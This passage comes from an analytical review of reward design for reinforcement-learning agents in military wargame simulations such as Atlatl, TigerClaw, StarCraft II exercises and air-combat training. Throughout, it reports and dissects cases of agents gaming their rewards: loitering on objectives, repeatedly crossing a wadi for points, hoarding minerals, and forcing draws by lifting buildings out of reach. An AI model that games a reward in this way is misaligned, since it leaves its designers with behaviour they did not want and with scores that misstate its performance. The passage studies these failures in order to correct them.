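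The early departure of the damaged left-hand unit is a smaller example of the same conflict. Leaving at once gives the unit two more turns in the city, which adds 2v to both the reward and the game score. But the right-hand unit then fights alone and loses 25 points of strength, which lowers the game score by 50 and doesn't affect the reward, because the unit survives. When v is 20, leaving early raises the reward by 40 and lowers the game score by 10. The thesis acknowledges the lower score but still counts the move as optimal.

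The test results show that agents did this. One averaged a reward of 239.6 and a score of 115.1, exactly what 49 early departures and 51 joint finishes would give in 100 battles. In the two-against-two battle, whether reward and score diverged like this depended on chance, but here it depends on the agent's choice. Sending the damaged unit to seize the objective while its partner covers it may be good tactics, but with these reward values the agent chooses it only because there is no penalty for damage to a unit that survives.

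### Five positions for the city

In a second experiment, Cannon and Goericke kept the city's value at 24 points a turn but put the city in a different hexagon on each of five maps, with the units in the same places. They also gave the network an extra input that marked the city's location. Five agents were again used, and each trained on all five maps in rotation for 3 million steps, or roughly 600,000 steps per map. Each agent was then tested in 100 battles on every map.

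| Map | Position of the city | Best plan according to the thesis | Its reward | Its game score | Agents that learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under the Red unit | destroy Red, then occupy | 212.8, 388 or 436 | 44, 81.5 or 129.5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | nearer the right-hand Blue unit | fight, then occupy | 436 or 484 | 336 or 334 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | within reach on Blue's first turn | occupy, ignore Red | 480 | 480 | 5 of 5 |
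| 4 | farther off | destroy Red, then occupy | 340 | 240 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | nearer the left-hand Blue unit | fight, then occupy | 436 or 484 | 336 or 334 | 1 of 5 |

On map 3, one Blue unit entered the city on the first turn and stayed for all twenty turns, while the other did nothing. Occupying the city earned 24 points a turn, so leaving to destroy Red and then returning would have raised Blue's score only if the unit missed no more than four turns of occupation.

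The idle unit also contributes to the reward by staying out of danger, because losing it would cut the reward for the city from 24 points a turn to 12. The more the city is worth, the more the agent has to lose by risking any unit anywhere on the map.

On Map 1, Red starts in the city, and each turn it stays there subtracts 24 from Blue's game score but nothing from the training reward. Taking the city from Red one turn sooner therefore adds 48 points to the score but only 24 to the reward. An agent that never attacked would finish with a score of −480 and a reward of zero, the same reward as if the city had been empty. All the agents still attacked, because the reward for holding the city was enough incentive.

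The agents went against the reward on Map 5. Four of the five went straight to the city and earned 384 points, from sixteen turns of occupation at 24 points each. Fighting first would have earned 484 points if Red hit the unit nearer the city and 436 otherwise, because the fight takes up either none of the turns of occupation or two. Since it takes up one turn on average, skipping it would be better only if each turn were worth more than 100 points. Ignoring Red gave up an average of 76 points per battle.

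The same four agents did fight on map 2, where the numbers are identical and the two Blue units exchange roles. The reward cannot explain the difference, because one network, trained once on one reward, handled Red correctly on one side of the map and ignored it on the other.

The thesis again attributes this to too little exploration, which is probably part of the answer but does not explain why the problem was confined to one map. If the two maps were equally hard, five successes out of five on map 2 and one out of five on map 5 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The order in which the units act may contribute, though the thesis does not examine this. That order is fixed, so swapping the units' roles does not produce an exact mirror image, and the unit that has to leave for the city may act first on one map and second on the other.

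A designer who sees an agent sitting on an objective should therefore work out the break-even penalty before changing anything. On map 3, and in the first experiment at 60 points, the penalty was above break-even, so longer training would only have made the agents ignore Red more reliably. The remedy in those cases is a lower penalty or a larger reward for the fight. On map 5 the penalty was already far below break-even, so the remedy is to change the training rather than lower the penalty further, for example with more exploration, more time on that map or more agents to choose from. Other tests can identify a local optimum when the best plan is harder to calculate.

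The four agents on map 5 failed under the training reward, but they may have beaten the agent that learned the approved plan on game score, which Atlatl uses to rate the battle. If they reached the city without being shot at, their game score was 384, against about 335 for that agent.

### Paying once, on arrival

A designer who rewards the capture of a place only once doesn't have to decide how much to reward each turn of holding it. The simplest way to do this is to end the game when the place is captured. Moy and Shekh did so in 2019, when they used AlphaZero's method to train an agent to play Coral Sea, a wargame that the Australian Defence Force uses. In that method, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, a search program looks ahead from those suggestions, and the result of the game is the reward.

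In the scenario Cannon and Goericke describe, one Blue unit starts in a corner of a hexagonal map and has to reach the starting position of one Red unit in the opposite corner within a set number of rounds. If neither side does anything, Red wins. In each round, the players move, choose targets and fire. The player holding a card, which changes hands every round, moves and chooses targets first but fires second. Because the order changes, a Blue player who makes no mistakes always wins.

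An agent cannot collect this reward repeatedly, because it earns nothing before or after reaching the objective. Losses also need no separate weight, since a Blue side that loses its only unit cannot win. With more units they would need one, because a reward for the result alone would be the same whether one unit out of ten survived a victory or all ten did. It would also be the same whether Blue arrived in the third round or the last.

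Such a simple reward makes learning slow, because an untrained agent seldom crosses the whole map under fire. Moy and Shekh left the reward unchanged and guided the agent's actions instead. On each move, with a fixed probability, the agent followed a simple script rather than its own search. One script always moved towards the objective. Another did the same but entered the range of Red's weapons only when Blue held the card. Cannon and Goericke report that this cut training from about 24 hours to 15 minutes. The trained agent learned to play optimally and outperformed the scripts that had guided it.

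That last result matters because imitation could have left the agent repeating the scripts' mistakes. The agent used the scripts to decide which actions to try, but still judged those actions by the result of the game. The test was small, however, with two units and a winning line that the researchers knew in advance. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) has since combined AlphaZero with a network that has a memory, to handle wargames with hundreds of units. Learning from results alone is still hard even in much simpler games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), extra supervision improved AlphaZero's play at Connect Four but did not make it perfect.

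Sun and colleagues, mostly at Nanjing University, kept the flag and added guidance to the reward as well. In *Research and Implementation of Intelligent Decision Based on a Priori Knowledge* (2020), two Red tank platoons fight two Blue ones on a map of 66 by 51 hexagons. A side wins by seizing a control point worth 80 points or by destroying both enemy platoons. Red learns and Blue follows fixed rules. Red's training reward has these parts:

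- for each move, a base reward minus the square of the distance to the control point
- for taking the control point, a "larger value"
- for a shot that hits, a fixed reward, and nothing for a miss

Squaring the distance makes the incentive to move closer strongest when the tank is far from the flag. Moving from ten hexagons away to nine improves the next reward by 19 points, while moving from two to one improves it by only 3. More importantly, the formula rewards the tank's position at every step, whereas potential-based shaping would reward only the change in position. This makes the size of the base reward critical, but the paper gives only a symbol for it, not a value.

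If the base reward is 10, a tank that waits one hexagon from the flag receives 9 points a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting there forever has a total discounted return of 90, so the agent will take the flag only if doing so has a higher return. This is the same problem as with the city, except that here the agent would be rewarded for staying next to the objective.

A base reward of zero creates the opposite risk. Red now loses points for every step it spends away from the flag, 400 at a distance of twenty hexagons. The quickest way to stop losing points is to end the game, which Red can do by losing both platoons. A large reward for the flag may well have prevented this, and the paper does not report agents that lost deliberately. It does mention that early in training a tank would move back and forth around one spot before it learned the shortest path.

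Sun and colleagues also built expert rules into the choice of action. Their basic learner, a deep Q-network, estimates for every available action the return that should follow, called its Q-value, and normally takes the action with the highest one. When the situation matches one of the experts' patterns, the modified learner blends the two opinions:

Q_F = μQ_p + (1 − μ)Q

Here Q is the network's estimate, Q_p is the experts' rating of the same action, and μ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the experts' rating. At μ = 1, the choice of action depends only on the experts' rules. As in Coral Sea, the rules influence which actions the agent tries but don't change its reward.

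After 24 hours of training each, the basic learner won 57 per cent of its games against the rule-based Blue side and the modified one won 67 per cent. According to the paper, the basic learner took 32 hours 39 minutes to reach a stable win rate of 80 per cent, and the modified one took 23 hours 17 minutes. The modified learner's figures are hard to reconcile, because a learner with a stable win rate of 80 per cent after about 23 hours should not be winning 67 per cent after 24, unless the figures come from separate runs that varied a good deal.

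The win rates are also weak evidence about the effect of the reward for hits, because fixed rules governed most of the shooting. For example, the rules kept a tank moving towards the objective while the enemy was more than twelve hexagons away, and determined when it fired once the enemy was closer. The paper plots the points for reaching the goal, for kills and for survival separately, a practice worth imitating. Readers can then see whether an agent is winning by reaching the goal or by attrition, which a single total, like the 180 points in the city experiment, can hide.

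### Choosing between the two

A one-time reward for entering the city would have changed the first city experiment, because no reward, however large, would have made the agent ignore Red. If the first Blue unit to enter the city had earned a single reward P, without discounting, going straight there would have earned P. Fighting first would have earned P + 100, because the battle is long enough for both.

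However, a unit that has collected a one-time reward has no reason to stay. In Coral Sea and the flag game this doesn't matter because the game is then over. In a battle that continues, the unit can leave, or step out and back in for another reward unless the penalty for leaving is as large as the reward for entering, as at the wadi in TigerClaw. Rewarding only possession at the end of the battle also prevents the unit from collecting the reward repeatedly, but the agent then learns nothing about the objective until the last turn, and it may leave the place empty until just before then.

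A reward for each turn a place is held makes sense when the commander loses something every turn it is not in friendly hands, as with a supply route or a crossing that other units are waiting to use. The reward should reflect that loss, and the designer can check it against every other task by dividing that task's reward by the turns it would take. If Cannon and Goericke had wanted their agents to clear Red out before settling in the city, any reward below about 33 points per turn would have favoured that order. Map 3 would have needed a lower reward than map 5 because its city was so close to Blue's start, so using the same reward for every city does not favour the same order of tasks on every map.

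## Combining objectives in larger ground and naval battles

A reward for a brigade attack has to cover movement, kills and losses together, so the weights determine how much of one the agent will give up for another. The US Army Research Laboratory's TigerClaw scenario is useful for studying these trade-offs because the laboratory built it in two simulators, with a different reward in each. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) gives the terms of both rewards.

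Military experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote the scenario. Blue is a task force with Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles, artillery and helicopters. It must cross the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy the Red force and seize an objective called Lion, so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. The two simulators were the modified StarCraft II described earlier and OpSim, a fast battle simulation that the contractor Cole Engineering Services built to compare plans inside the Army's command software.

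| Simulator | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | OPFOR platoon destroyed | 10 |
| StarCraft II | BLUEFOR platoon destroyed | −10 |
| StarCraft II | BLUEFOR platoon crosses the Wadi to the east | +10 |
| OpSim | Friendly damaged | −0.5 |
| OpSim | Friendly destroyed | −1.0 |
| OpSim | Enemy damaged | 0.5 |
| OpSim | Enemy destroyed | 1.0 |
| OpSim | Distance from goal | −0.01 × km from goal destination |

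OPFOR is Red and BLUEFOR is Blue. Goecks and colleagues add that the distance term in OpSim applies at every step.

None of the StarCraft II terms rewards seizing Lion. The only advance they reward is crossing the wadi, so an agent that crosses, destroys the Red platoons within reach and stops short of Lion loses no reward.

### The price of a crossing

The StarCraft II table in Narayanan and colleagues' report lists no penalty for going back over the wadi. Elsewhere, the report gives a 10-point penalty for retreating, which Goecks and colleagues repeat, but the summary of the reward alongside the results omits it again. The difference matters because a platoon can cross the wadi any number of times.

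With the penalty, as the earlier check of this reward showed, going back and forth never earns more than crossing once and staying.

Without the penalty, every round trip would earn 10 points. The laboratory ran 8 million training steps, or 12,800 battles, a day, so an average battle lasted 625 steps. Assuming a platoon near a crossing point needed 25 steps for a round trip, it could earn 250 points in an average battle, as much as Blue would earn for destroying 25 Red platoons. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeated round trips would still have a return of about 45, compared with 10 for a single crossing.

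The published agent almost certainly didn't shuttle for reward, because its total reward was close to a human player's and a shuttling agent would have scored far higher. Either the penalty was in force or the agent never found the loop.

One crossing is worth exactly one lost platoon, or one destroyed Red platoon. The table counts crossings by platoon, while the text speaks of the Blue Force crossing. The table is probably right, because the report's explanation of how StarCraft II triggers work uses the example of a single unit entering a region and gaining points. If so, and no platoon goes back,

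reward = 10 × (crossings + Red platoons destroyed − Blue platoons destroyed)

An invented force of ten Blue platoons shows which plans this formula favours.

| Plan | Crossings | Red destroyed | Blue destroyed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the west bank, out of contact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All cross and Red destroys them all | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Six cross, four support them by fire from the west bank | 6 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
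| All cross | 10 | 5 | 4 | 110 |

A task force that gets every platoon to the far bank and then loses them all scores the same as one that never moved, because each platoon adds 10 points by crossing and its loss subtracts 10. The last two rows show a less extreme version of the same trade. Moving the four supporting platoons across adds 40 points, so the move raises the score even if it leads to the loss of two more platoons and destroys no more of the enemy. Most commanders would want a good reason to give up their covering fire and lose two more platoons.

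If the crossing bonus is meant to reward having living platoons on the far bank, the designer can subtract the 10 points when a platoon dies there, much as potential-based shaping subtracts the value of a state that the agent leaves. The annihilated force would then score −100. If the whole force received the 10 points only once, crossing would offset the loss of only one platoon.

### The human baseline

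Narayanan and colleagues trained the StarCraft II agent on 8,000 simulated battles against one of the game's rule-based opponents. They then tested it in 100 battles and compared its results with those of a random agent and of one human player, who fought ten battles. The trained agent earned a slightly better reward than the human and had fewer Blue casualties, but they plot the results and do not give the averages in the text.

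Goecks and colleagues describe the same result in the same terms, but in their introduction they claim that the trained algorithms can "significantly outperform" human and doctrine-based baselines. Ten battles played by one person cannot support the claim about the human baseline. If results varied equally from battle to battle for both, the human's average was about three times as uncertain as the agent's. A different player might also have done much better or worse.

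The random agent was a very weak baseline. The researchers had modified the Blue units so that they would not fire without an order, even in self-defence, so a force under random orders would fail to shoot back for much of the battle. The same change may have handicapped the human, who had to order units manually to return fire when a soldier would do so unprompted.

Under this reward formula, if two players have equal rewards but one lost fewer platoons, that player must have made fewer crossings or destroyed fewer Red platoons. For example, if the agent lost three fewer platoons than the human and finished 10 points ahead, it made two fewer crossings and kills combined. The agent did at least as well as the human on crossings and kills combined only if its lead in reward was at least ten times the difference in platoons lost. "Slightly better" with fewer casualties may therefore describe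 a more cautious attack that achieved less. Data on Red losses and possession of Lion would settle the question, but the paper plots only total reward and Blue casualties.

They also do not state what they asked the human to do. If the player was trying to maximise the score, the agent won a fair contest by a small margin, though perhaps only by chance. If the player was trying to carry out the mission, the score measured something else. The player might have left mortars on the west bank to support the crossing, lowering the score by 10 points per platoon, or lost platoons taking Lion, which earned no reward. The agent's small lead would then not show which of them commanded better. It would be mildly good news about the reward, however, because someone playing sensibly for the mission also scored well.

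A better test would give both sides the same written orders and judge them on results not included in the reward, such as who held Lion at the end and what Blue had left to continue with.

### Charging for distance at every step

In OpSim, the distance term subtracts 0.01 points per step for each kilometre between a unit and its goal. A unit that stays 10 kilometres from its goal therefore loses one point in ten steps, the same penalty as for the destruction of one friendly unit.

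Designers use such a penalty to make an agent hurry, but it can also make a unit lose more points by surviving than by being destroyed. Suppose a unit is stuck 10 kilometres from its goal with 50 steps left. If the penalty stops when the unit is destroyed, the unit loses 5 points by surviving but only 1 point if Red destroys it immediately. Narayanan and colleagues do not state whether their penalty stops at that point. The safe choice is to keep applying it to destroyed units until the battle ends.

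Judging by the published totals, combat seems to have counted for much more than these weights imply. For the policy version that Goecks and colleagues tested, the average training reward was 195 for Blue and −317 for Red. If both sides used the same formula, every point one side gained from damage or destruction was a point lost by the other. The combat terms then cancel when the two totals are added, leaving −122, the combined distance penalty for both sides. Blue's net gain from combat must then have been between 195 and 317 points.

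In the test battles, Red lost an average of 8.4 units and Blue 0.4. At 1.5 points for a unit first damaged and then destroyed, that difference is worth only 12 points. Something must have multiplied the combat rewards at least fifteenfold. OpSim may have counted every vehicle in a company separately, rewarded damage again on each step, or added up the same reward for several Blue units. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and each possibility would give distance a different weight relative to combat. Anyone copying the weights −1.0 and −0.01 without knowing what counts as one loss could produce a very different agent.

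Narayanan and colleagues report an earlier run with averages of 200 and −322. These also add up to −122, so the two runs probably had the same distance penalties and differed only in the fighting.

The baseline in OpSim was a rule-based commander that military experts had written from doctrine. Goecks and colleagues report that, over 100 test battles, the learning agent cut average Blue losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red losses from 5.4 to 8.4. This is stronger evidence than the StarCraft II comparison because it includes losses on both sides and the improvement is large, but it does not show whether Blue took its objectives. The rule-based commander was also not designed to maximise the reward, and a doctrinal attack may accept losses to take ground on time.

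The agent achieved this by fighting only with its armour and mechanised infantry companies, and Narayanan and colleagues credit it with learning to protect its vulnerable units. A simpler explanation may be that some support units stayed out of the fight because they lost points for moving. Before training the agent, Narayanan and colleagues changed the reward for units that had no assigned goal, but they do not describe the change. In a later version of the project, Park, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, penalised such units whenever they moved. The earlier agent may have trained under the same rule.

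Park and colleagues warn that a reward made of enemy and own losses can teach an agent to avoid combat, the problem that a high loss exchange rate caused in Atlatl. They kept both terms, added the penalty for distance from the objectives in the operations order, and scaled each component to lie between −2 and 2. Red followed a fixed plan written by people, and each side had 13 units. They trained the agent for two weeks on about a million battles and watched recordings of it at four points:

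| Battles | Training steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | units move at random |
| 30,000 | 9 million | Apache helicopters attack Red; ground units do not reach their goals |
| 420,000 | 126 million | tanks call for artillery fire and advance on Red's headquarters |
| 950,000 | 285 million | a tank company takes a northern route to Red's artillery; Blue reaches its objectives |

The agent learned to destroy enemy units long before it learned to take ground, although the distance penalty applied from the first step. This order makes sense because ground units that advance before the helicopters have cleared the way are likely to be lost, so at first advancing reduces the distance penalty but increases the penalty for losses.

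In ten evaluation runs, the final agent destroyed all of Red's forces and lost fewer than a fifth of its scouts and of its armour platoon. The distance penalty discourages detours like the agent's northern route, because they normally keep a unit away from its goal for longer. The agent must therefore have gained enough reward elsewhere to make up for the penalty. Red's plan never changed, so the route may work only against an enemy that always leaves the north unwatched.

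Goecks and colleagues also report that, in early experiments, the agent drove armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. They found such faults only by inspecting trained agents afterwards, because the training figures did not reveal them. Both TigerClaw rewards would encourage this shortcut. In StarCraft II a crossing earns 10 points wherever it happens, and in OpSim a straight line reduces the distance penalty fastest. The fault was in the terrain model, however, and lowering the reward for crossing would also have weakened the agent's incentive to cross at the proper places.

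All these weights stay fixed during training, but a commander's priorities change with each order. Narayanan and colleagues planned to add rewards for keeping units together as teams and for attacking the intended objective together. Another response was the natural-language guidance that Möbius and colleagues tried. *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements* (Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021) used doctrine for guidance.

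### Score or victory in StarCraft II

The Army researchers had good reason to replace StarCraft II's built-in score, which rises as a player gathers resources and builds. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried training on it in 2017, when they released the software that connects learning agents to the game. They trained some agents on the full game with the built-in score as the reward, and others with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

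Most of the agents trained on the score kept their starting workers mining and built nothing. Mining raised the score steadily, and almost any other order an untrained agent gave was likely to interrupt it. A human would recognise this local optimum as useless, because a player who never builds an army cannot win.

The agents trained on wins did not beat the game's easiest opponent either. The most successful of them used one faction's ability to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of reach. The opponent then struggled to finish the game within the time limit, which turned losses into draws. The reward for a draw was one point higher than for a defeat, so this was progress by the designer's own measure. It was still far from a victory, which the agents had almost no chance of reaching by chance.

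### Guiding a beginner and then removing the guidance

The Naval Research Laboratory ran into the same difficulty in 2019, when a small team tried to reproduce AlphaStar, DeepMind's much stronger StarCraft II program. *BETASTAR* (Smith, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) includes progress reports by the summer interns who did much of the work, and these are unusually frank about what failed. The team had little computing power and never reached full battles, but it tested shaped rewards on two of the game's training exercises.

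In the first exercise, a soldier (a "marine") walks to a beacon, which then reappears elsewhere. The original reward was 1 point per beacon, and agents needed 600 to 1,000 episodes to learn the task. The intern Evan Reilly considered three denser rewards in turn:

- a reward for every second spent near the beacon, growing as the marine gets closer
- 1 point for each second in which the marine gets closer and −1 for each in which it moves away, with 10 points for reaching the beacon and −10 for never reaching it
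- a reward or penalty that depends on how much closer or farther away the marine has moved in the last second

The first version would have rewarded loitering next to the beacon, like the city bonus in Atlatl. The second has a less obvious loophole because it ignores how far the marine moves. A marine can walk mostly sideways for three seconds, getting slightly closer each second, then step straight back to its original distance in the fourth, gaining 2 points per cycle. Collecting beacons would normally earn more, but an agent early in training might find this loop first. The third version closes the loophole, apart from rounding errors, because the gains and losses over any round trip cancel.

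Reilly chose the third version mainly because he expected it to point the marine more directly at the beacon. With it, ten training runs reached the target score after about 65 episodes on average. This is only roughly comparable with the 600 to 1,000 episodes, because the scores were on a new scale and he set the target at the point where the marine seemed to go straight from beacon to beacon. Still, the choice of target can't easily explain a tenfold difference.

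Reilly then tried to fade out the shaping by measuring the marine's progress at longer and longer intervals. Four runs of one schedule took 54, 55, 70 and 80 episodes to learn the task, no better than constant shaping. With a second schedule, one run had still not learned the task after hundreds of episodes. Reilly left that run out of the averages, so they make the schedule look more reliable than it was.

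The second exercise was closer to a military plan because it required several steps in order. The agent had to gather minerals, build supply depots and barracks, and then train marines. Originally it earned points only for marines, but Reilly gave it 1 point for a worker, 2 for a depot, 4 for a barracks and 8 for a marine. After 2,663 episodes it trained about 2.8 marines per episode, hardly more than the 2.5 trained by an agent acting at random. Soon afterwards it began to collect minerals and do nothing else.

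The agent hoarded minerals because it had stopped doing the things that earned reward. Minerals themselves earned none, so this was not objective farming. Reilly responded with a penalty of 4 points for every ten seconds in which the agent held more than 300 minerals. A new agent trained this way did almost nothing and took the penalty. This is probably because an agent that has not learned to spend minerals incurs the penalty whatever it tries, and so learns nothing from it. The same penalty reduced hoarding in the agent that had already learned to build, which reached 3 marines per episode.

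Reilly then put that agent back on the original reward, which gave points only for marines. After another 5,000 episodes, it produced about 10 marines per episode. This was a single agent, and he did not train another on the original reward alone for the same total time, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The method still deserves attention because, when training ends on the reward for the actual goal, the intermediate rewards affect how the agent behaves at the start of that stage, and any bad habits they caused are no longer rewarded. TigerClaw's crossing reward could have been used this way, followed by a final stage that rewarded only the capture of Lion with enough of the force intact.

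Another intern, Luke Veenhuis, tried to achieve both with a single reward. The points for depots and barracks shrank during each episode, so marines became worth more than depots after about a quarter of the episode and more than barracks after about half. Most of his agents performed poorly, a few did well, and he drew no firm conclusion.

### Red forces at sea

The same memorandum proposes a naval scenario based on intercepting smugglers in the Gulf of Mexico and the eastern Pacific. Blue has two scouts, one slow vessel that can make an arrest, and three stations that imitate brief satellite passes. Red sends one fast boat at a time, which can deliver its cargo on the far shore for a high reward or drop it in mid-ocean for a lower one. After each delivery, a new boat sets out from the start. Red gains and Blue loses when a boat gets through, and the reverse happens when Blue catches one.

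The team proposed the scenario but reported no training on it, though one effect of its reward can be worked out. If the ocean drop is halfway across, Red can make two drops in the time of one shore delivery. Even with no risk of arrest, shore delivery is better only if it earns more than twice as much. A designer who made it "more valuable" without more than doubling its reward might get a Red force that never approached the coast, and Blue would then learn to patrol the wrong area.

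The US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center trained maritime Red agents by deep reinforcement learning in fiscal year 2021. *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024) reports that the aim was credible behaviour in a wargame for comparing military plans, and that the later project looked for ways to improve the agents' behaviour. Credible behaviour is harder to achieve than winning. An opponent that wins by shuttling between two points may earn a high reward and still be useless to the planners it is meant to test.

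The center also developed displays to help mission planners and agent trainers understand the agents. *Enabling understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) agent wargaming decisions* describes charts of training results, heat maps of the agents' paths, pictures of the network's weights and graphs of ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of a system to see what changes. The heat map is the most useful of these for checking a reward because it immediately shows whether a ship is circling near an objective or never leaving port, while a training curve can rise smoothly in both cases.

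### Shaped rewards in 2026

StarCraft II researchers still use shaped rewards. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a civilian benchmark from Pennsylvania State University that resembles a small TigerClaw. A cliff with two bridges divides the map. Five Blue marines can win by reaching an unguarded beacon or by destroying three, five or eight Red marines, who stand still until provoked.

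The recommended reward combines movement towards the beacon, movement towards the enemy, damage, kills and losses. At the end of the battle, the agent receives one further amount:

| Outcome | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the beacon | +25 |
| Destroys all Red units | +10 |
| Loses all Blue units | −10 |
| Runs out of time | −15 |

Panda and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for 10 million steps each, with three runs per map. The main experiments all used this reward, so they do not measure how much shaping helped. Even with shaping, the agents did not win reliably. Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely won by combat, even with five marines against three. When the beacon and the enemy were equally far away, win rates generally stayed below 60 per cent. The agents did best when the beacon was on their own side of the map.

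Adding two distance rewards together may have caused part of the problem. On the maps where the beacon and the enemy were on opposite sides, each step towards one was usually a step away from the other, so the rewards partly cancelled. But timeouts also dominated on the maps where both were on the far side and crossing brought the agent closer to both, so cancellation cannot be the whole explanation.

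The final rewards also have a flaw. The penalty is 15 points for running out of time and 10 for losing the whole squad, apparently to discourage delay. But with a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, a 15-point penalty more than 40 steps away counts for less than a 10-point penalty now. An agent that expects to lose any fight would then prefer to wait. Walking to the unguarded beacon for 25 points would be much better than either, but the same agents often failed to do it.

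## Rewarding position, shots and survival in air combat

A fight between a few aircraft may contain only one or two hits, so a reward for kills is sparse, and with missiles it also depends on luck. Designers of air-combat agents therefore rarely rewarded kills alone. They also rewarded good shots, good firing positions and survival.

### Rewarding a shot by its chance of hitting

*Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015), from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, compared three rewards in the same simulated fight. Two Blue fighters modelled on the F-16, each with four medium-range missiles, flew into airspace that one Red fighter was patrolling. The first side to score a hit won.

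The Blue aircraft learned by dynamic scripting, a method that builds a script for each fight from human-written rules, such as "fire if an enemy is within 80 kilometres". Each rule has a weight that sets how likely it is to be included. After the fight, the reward raises or lowers the weights of the rules in that script.

The simplest of the three was the binary win-or-lose reward. The second added domain knowledge:

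reward = ¾ × outcome + ⅛ × duration + ⅛ × missile score

Duration is the share of the available time that had passed when the decisive hit occurred. After a win, the missile score is highest if Blue fired only one missile. After a loss, it rises with the number fired, because a team that found chances to shoot did better than one that found none.

The third reward depends on the probability of kill, the chance that a missile which reaches its target destroys it. In this simulation it fell in a straight line with the distance *d* that the missile had flown, in kilometres:

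P = (80 − d) ÷ 80

When a missile arrives, the aircraft that fired it receives

reward = P × (1 − all rewards already given in this fight)

The reward for each missile is the probability that it will be the first to hit, whether or not it actually hits. If the first two missiles have hit probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, the reward is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the second, which is the chance that the first misses and the second hits.

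Toubman and colleagues define the sum over all agents and all missiles, but do not make clear whether that includes Red's missiles. If it does, Blue's total equals its chance of winning, given the shots that both sides took. If the sum covers only Blue's missiles, the total is the chance that at least one of them hits, and a Red missile that arrives first does not reduce the total.

### A sound shot that misses

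Two hypothetical fights show how much the reward functions' scores can differ. In both, Blue fires one of its eight missiles and the fight lasts 40 per cent of the available time. In the first, the missile flies 20 kilometres and has a 75 per cent chance of hitting, but it misses, and Red's return shot then hits. In the second, the missile flies 64 kilometres with a 20 per cent chance of hitting, and it hits.

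Toubman's later dissertation gives the change in weight for a reward *r* as 100 × (*r* − 0.5), with a minimum of −25. The table is based on the assumption that the 2015 agents used the same rule.

| | Good shot misses, Blue loses | Poor shot hits, Blue wins |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 0 | 1 |
| Domain-knowledge reward | 0.066 | 0.925 |
| Probability-of-kill reward | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Weight change, binary | −25 | +50 |
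| Weight change, domain knowledge | −25 | +42.5 |
| Weight change, probability of kill | +25 | −25 |

Only the probability-of-kill reward strengthens the rules behind the good shot and weakens those behind the poor one. With enough repetitions, the binary reward would also favour the good shot, but it would still over-reward mediocre ones. The rules behind a shot with a 40 per cent chance of winning the fight gain 50 points of weight two times in five and lose 25 the other three, for an average gain of 5. Under the probability-of-kill reward, the same rules always lose 10. The difference comes from the lower limit on weight changes, which Toubman had introduced so that an unlucky miss would not remove a good rule from use.

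The limit also cancels much of the domain knowledge. A losing team can earn at most ⅛ + ⅛ = 0.25, which gives a weight change of exactly −25, the lower limit. Every loss therefore has the same effect, however long Blue survived and however many chances it found. The domain knowledge only grades wins, and part of that grading may have been backwards. The duration term, as worded in the 2015 paper, rewards a slow win more than a quick one. Toubman's dissertation reverses the term for wins.

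### What the comparison found

Red used four tactics. It engaged Blue on detection, did the same while evading missiles, held its fire until close range, or picked one of these at random and changed after a defeat. Toubman and colleagues ran the learning process 150 times for each combination of tactic and reward. Each run had 100 fights, or 300 against the evading and mixed tactics.

| Red's tactic | Gain over binary reward | Gain over domain-knowledge reward | Fights before results levelled off |
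|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10.9% | 10.0% | 40 |
| Evading | 15.0% | 18.1% | 150 |
| Close range | 12.4% | 19.4% | 50 |
| Mixed | 11.0% | 15.1% | 100 |

The gains are those of the probability-of-kill reward over the binary reward after learning had levelled off. With the probability-of-kill reward, Blue's win rate rose from about 30 per cent to over 70 per cent against the evading tactic and settled at around 65 per cent against the mixed tactic. Toubman and colleagues do not say whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases, so the binary reward's win rate against the mixed tactic could have been 54 per cent or nearly 59 per cent.

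The domain-knowledge reward did worse than the binary one against three of the four tactics, and the researchers concluded that the added knowledge was harmful in its current form. The limit on weight changes may explain this, since the extra terms made no difference to losses and only weakened the reinforcement of some wins.

Each figure comes from 150 runs, so the advantage of the probability-of-kill reward is unlikely to be luck. Its cause is less certain because the new reward differed from the binary one in two ways. It removed the chance element, and it went only to the aircraft that fired, whereas the binary reward apparently went to the whole team. A wingman that draws Red's attention while its leader shoots would share in the binary reward but earn nothing under the new one. Toubman raises this case in his dissertation as an objection to another team's formula. A fairer test would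 give both aircraft the same probability-of-kill reward.

The method also depends on the missile model. In the dissertation's simulation, the probability of kill is 1 up to 50 kilometres, 0.9 at 63, 0.1 at 71 and 0 at 80, so a missile that flies 20 kilometres receives the same reward as one that flies 50. Under the linear model used in 2015, the rewards were 0.75 at 20 kilometres and 0.375 at 50, which gave Blue a reason to get closer before firing.

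### Rewarding position and survival

Toubman's dissertation also describes three formulas from other groups, each of which handles the rarity of hits differently. Ma, Ma and Song (2014) rewarded the agent at every step for its position and heading relative to the enemy. The reward was scaled by range and was highest when the agent was behind the enemy and pointing at it. Toubman objects that, depending on the discount factor, such a reward may keep an agent from briefly accepting a worse position to set up a better shot, as in a defensive turn before a missile launch.

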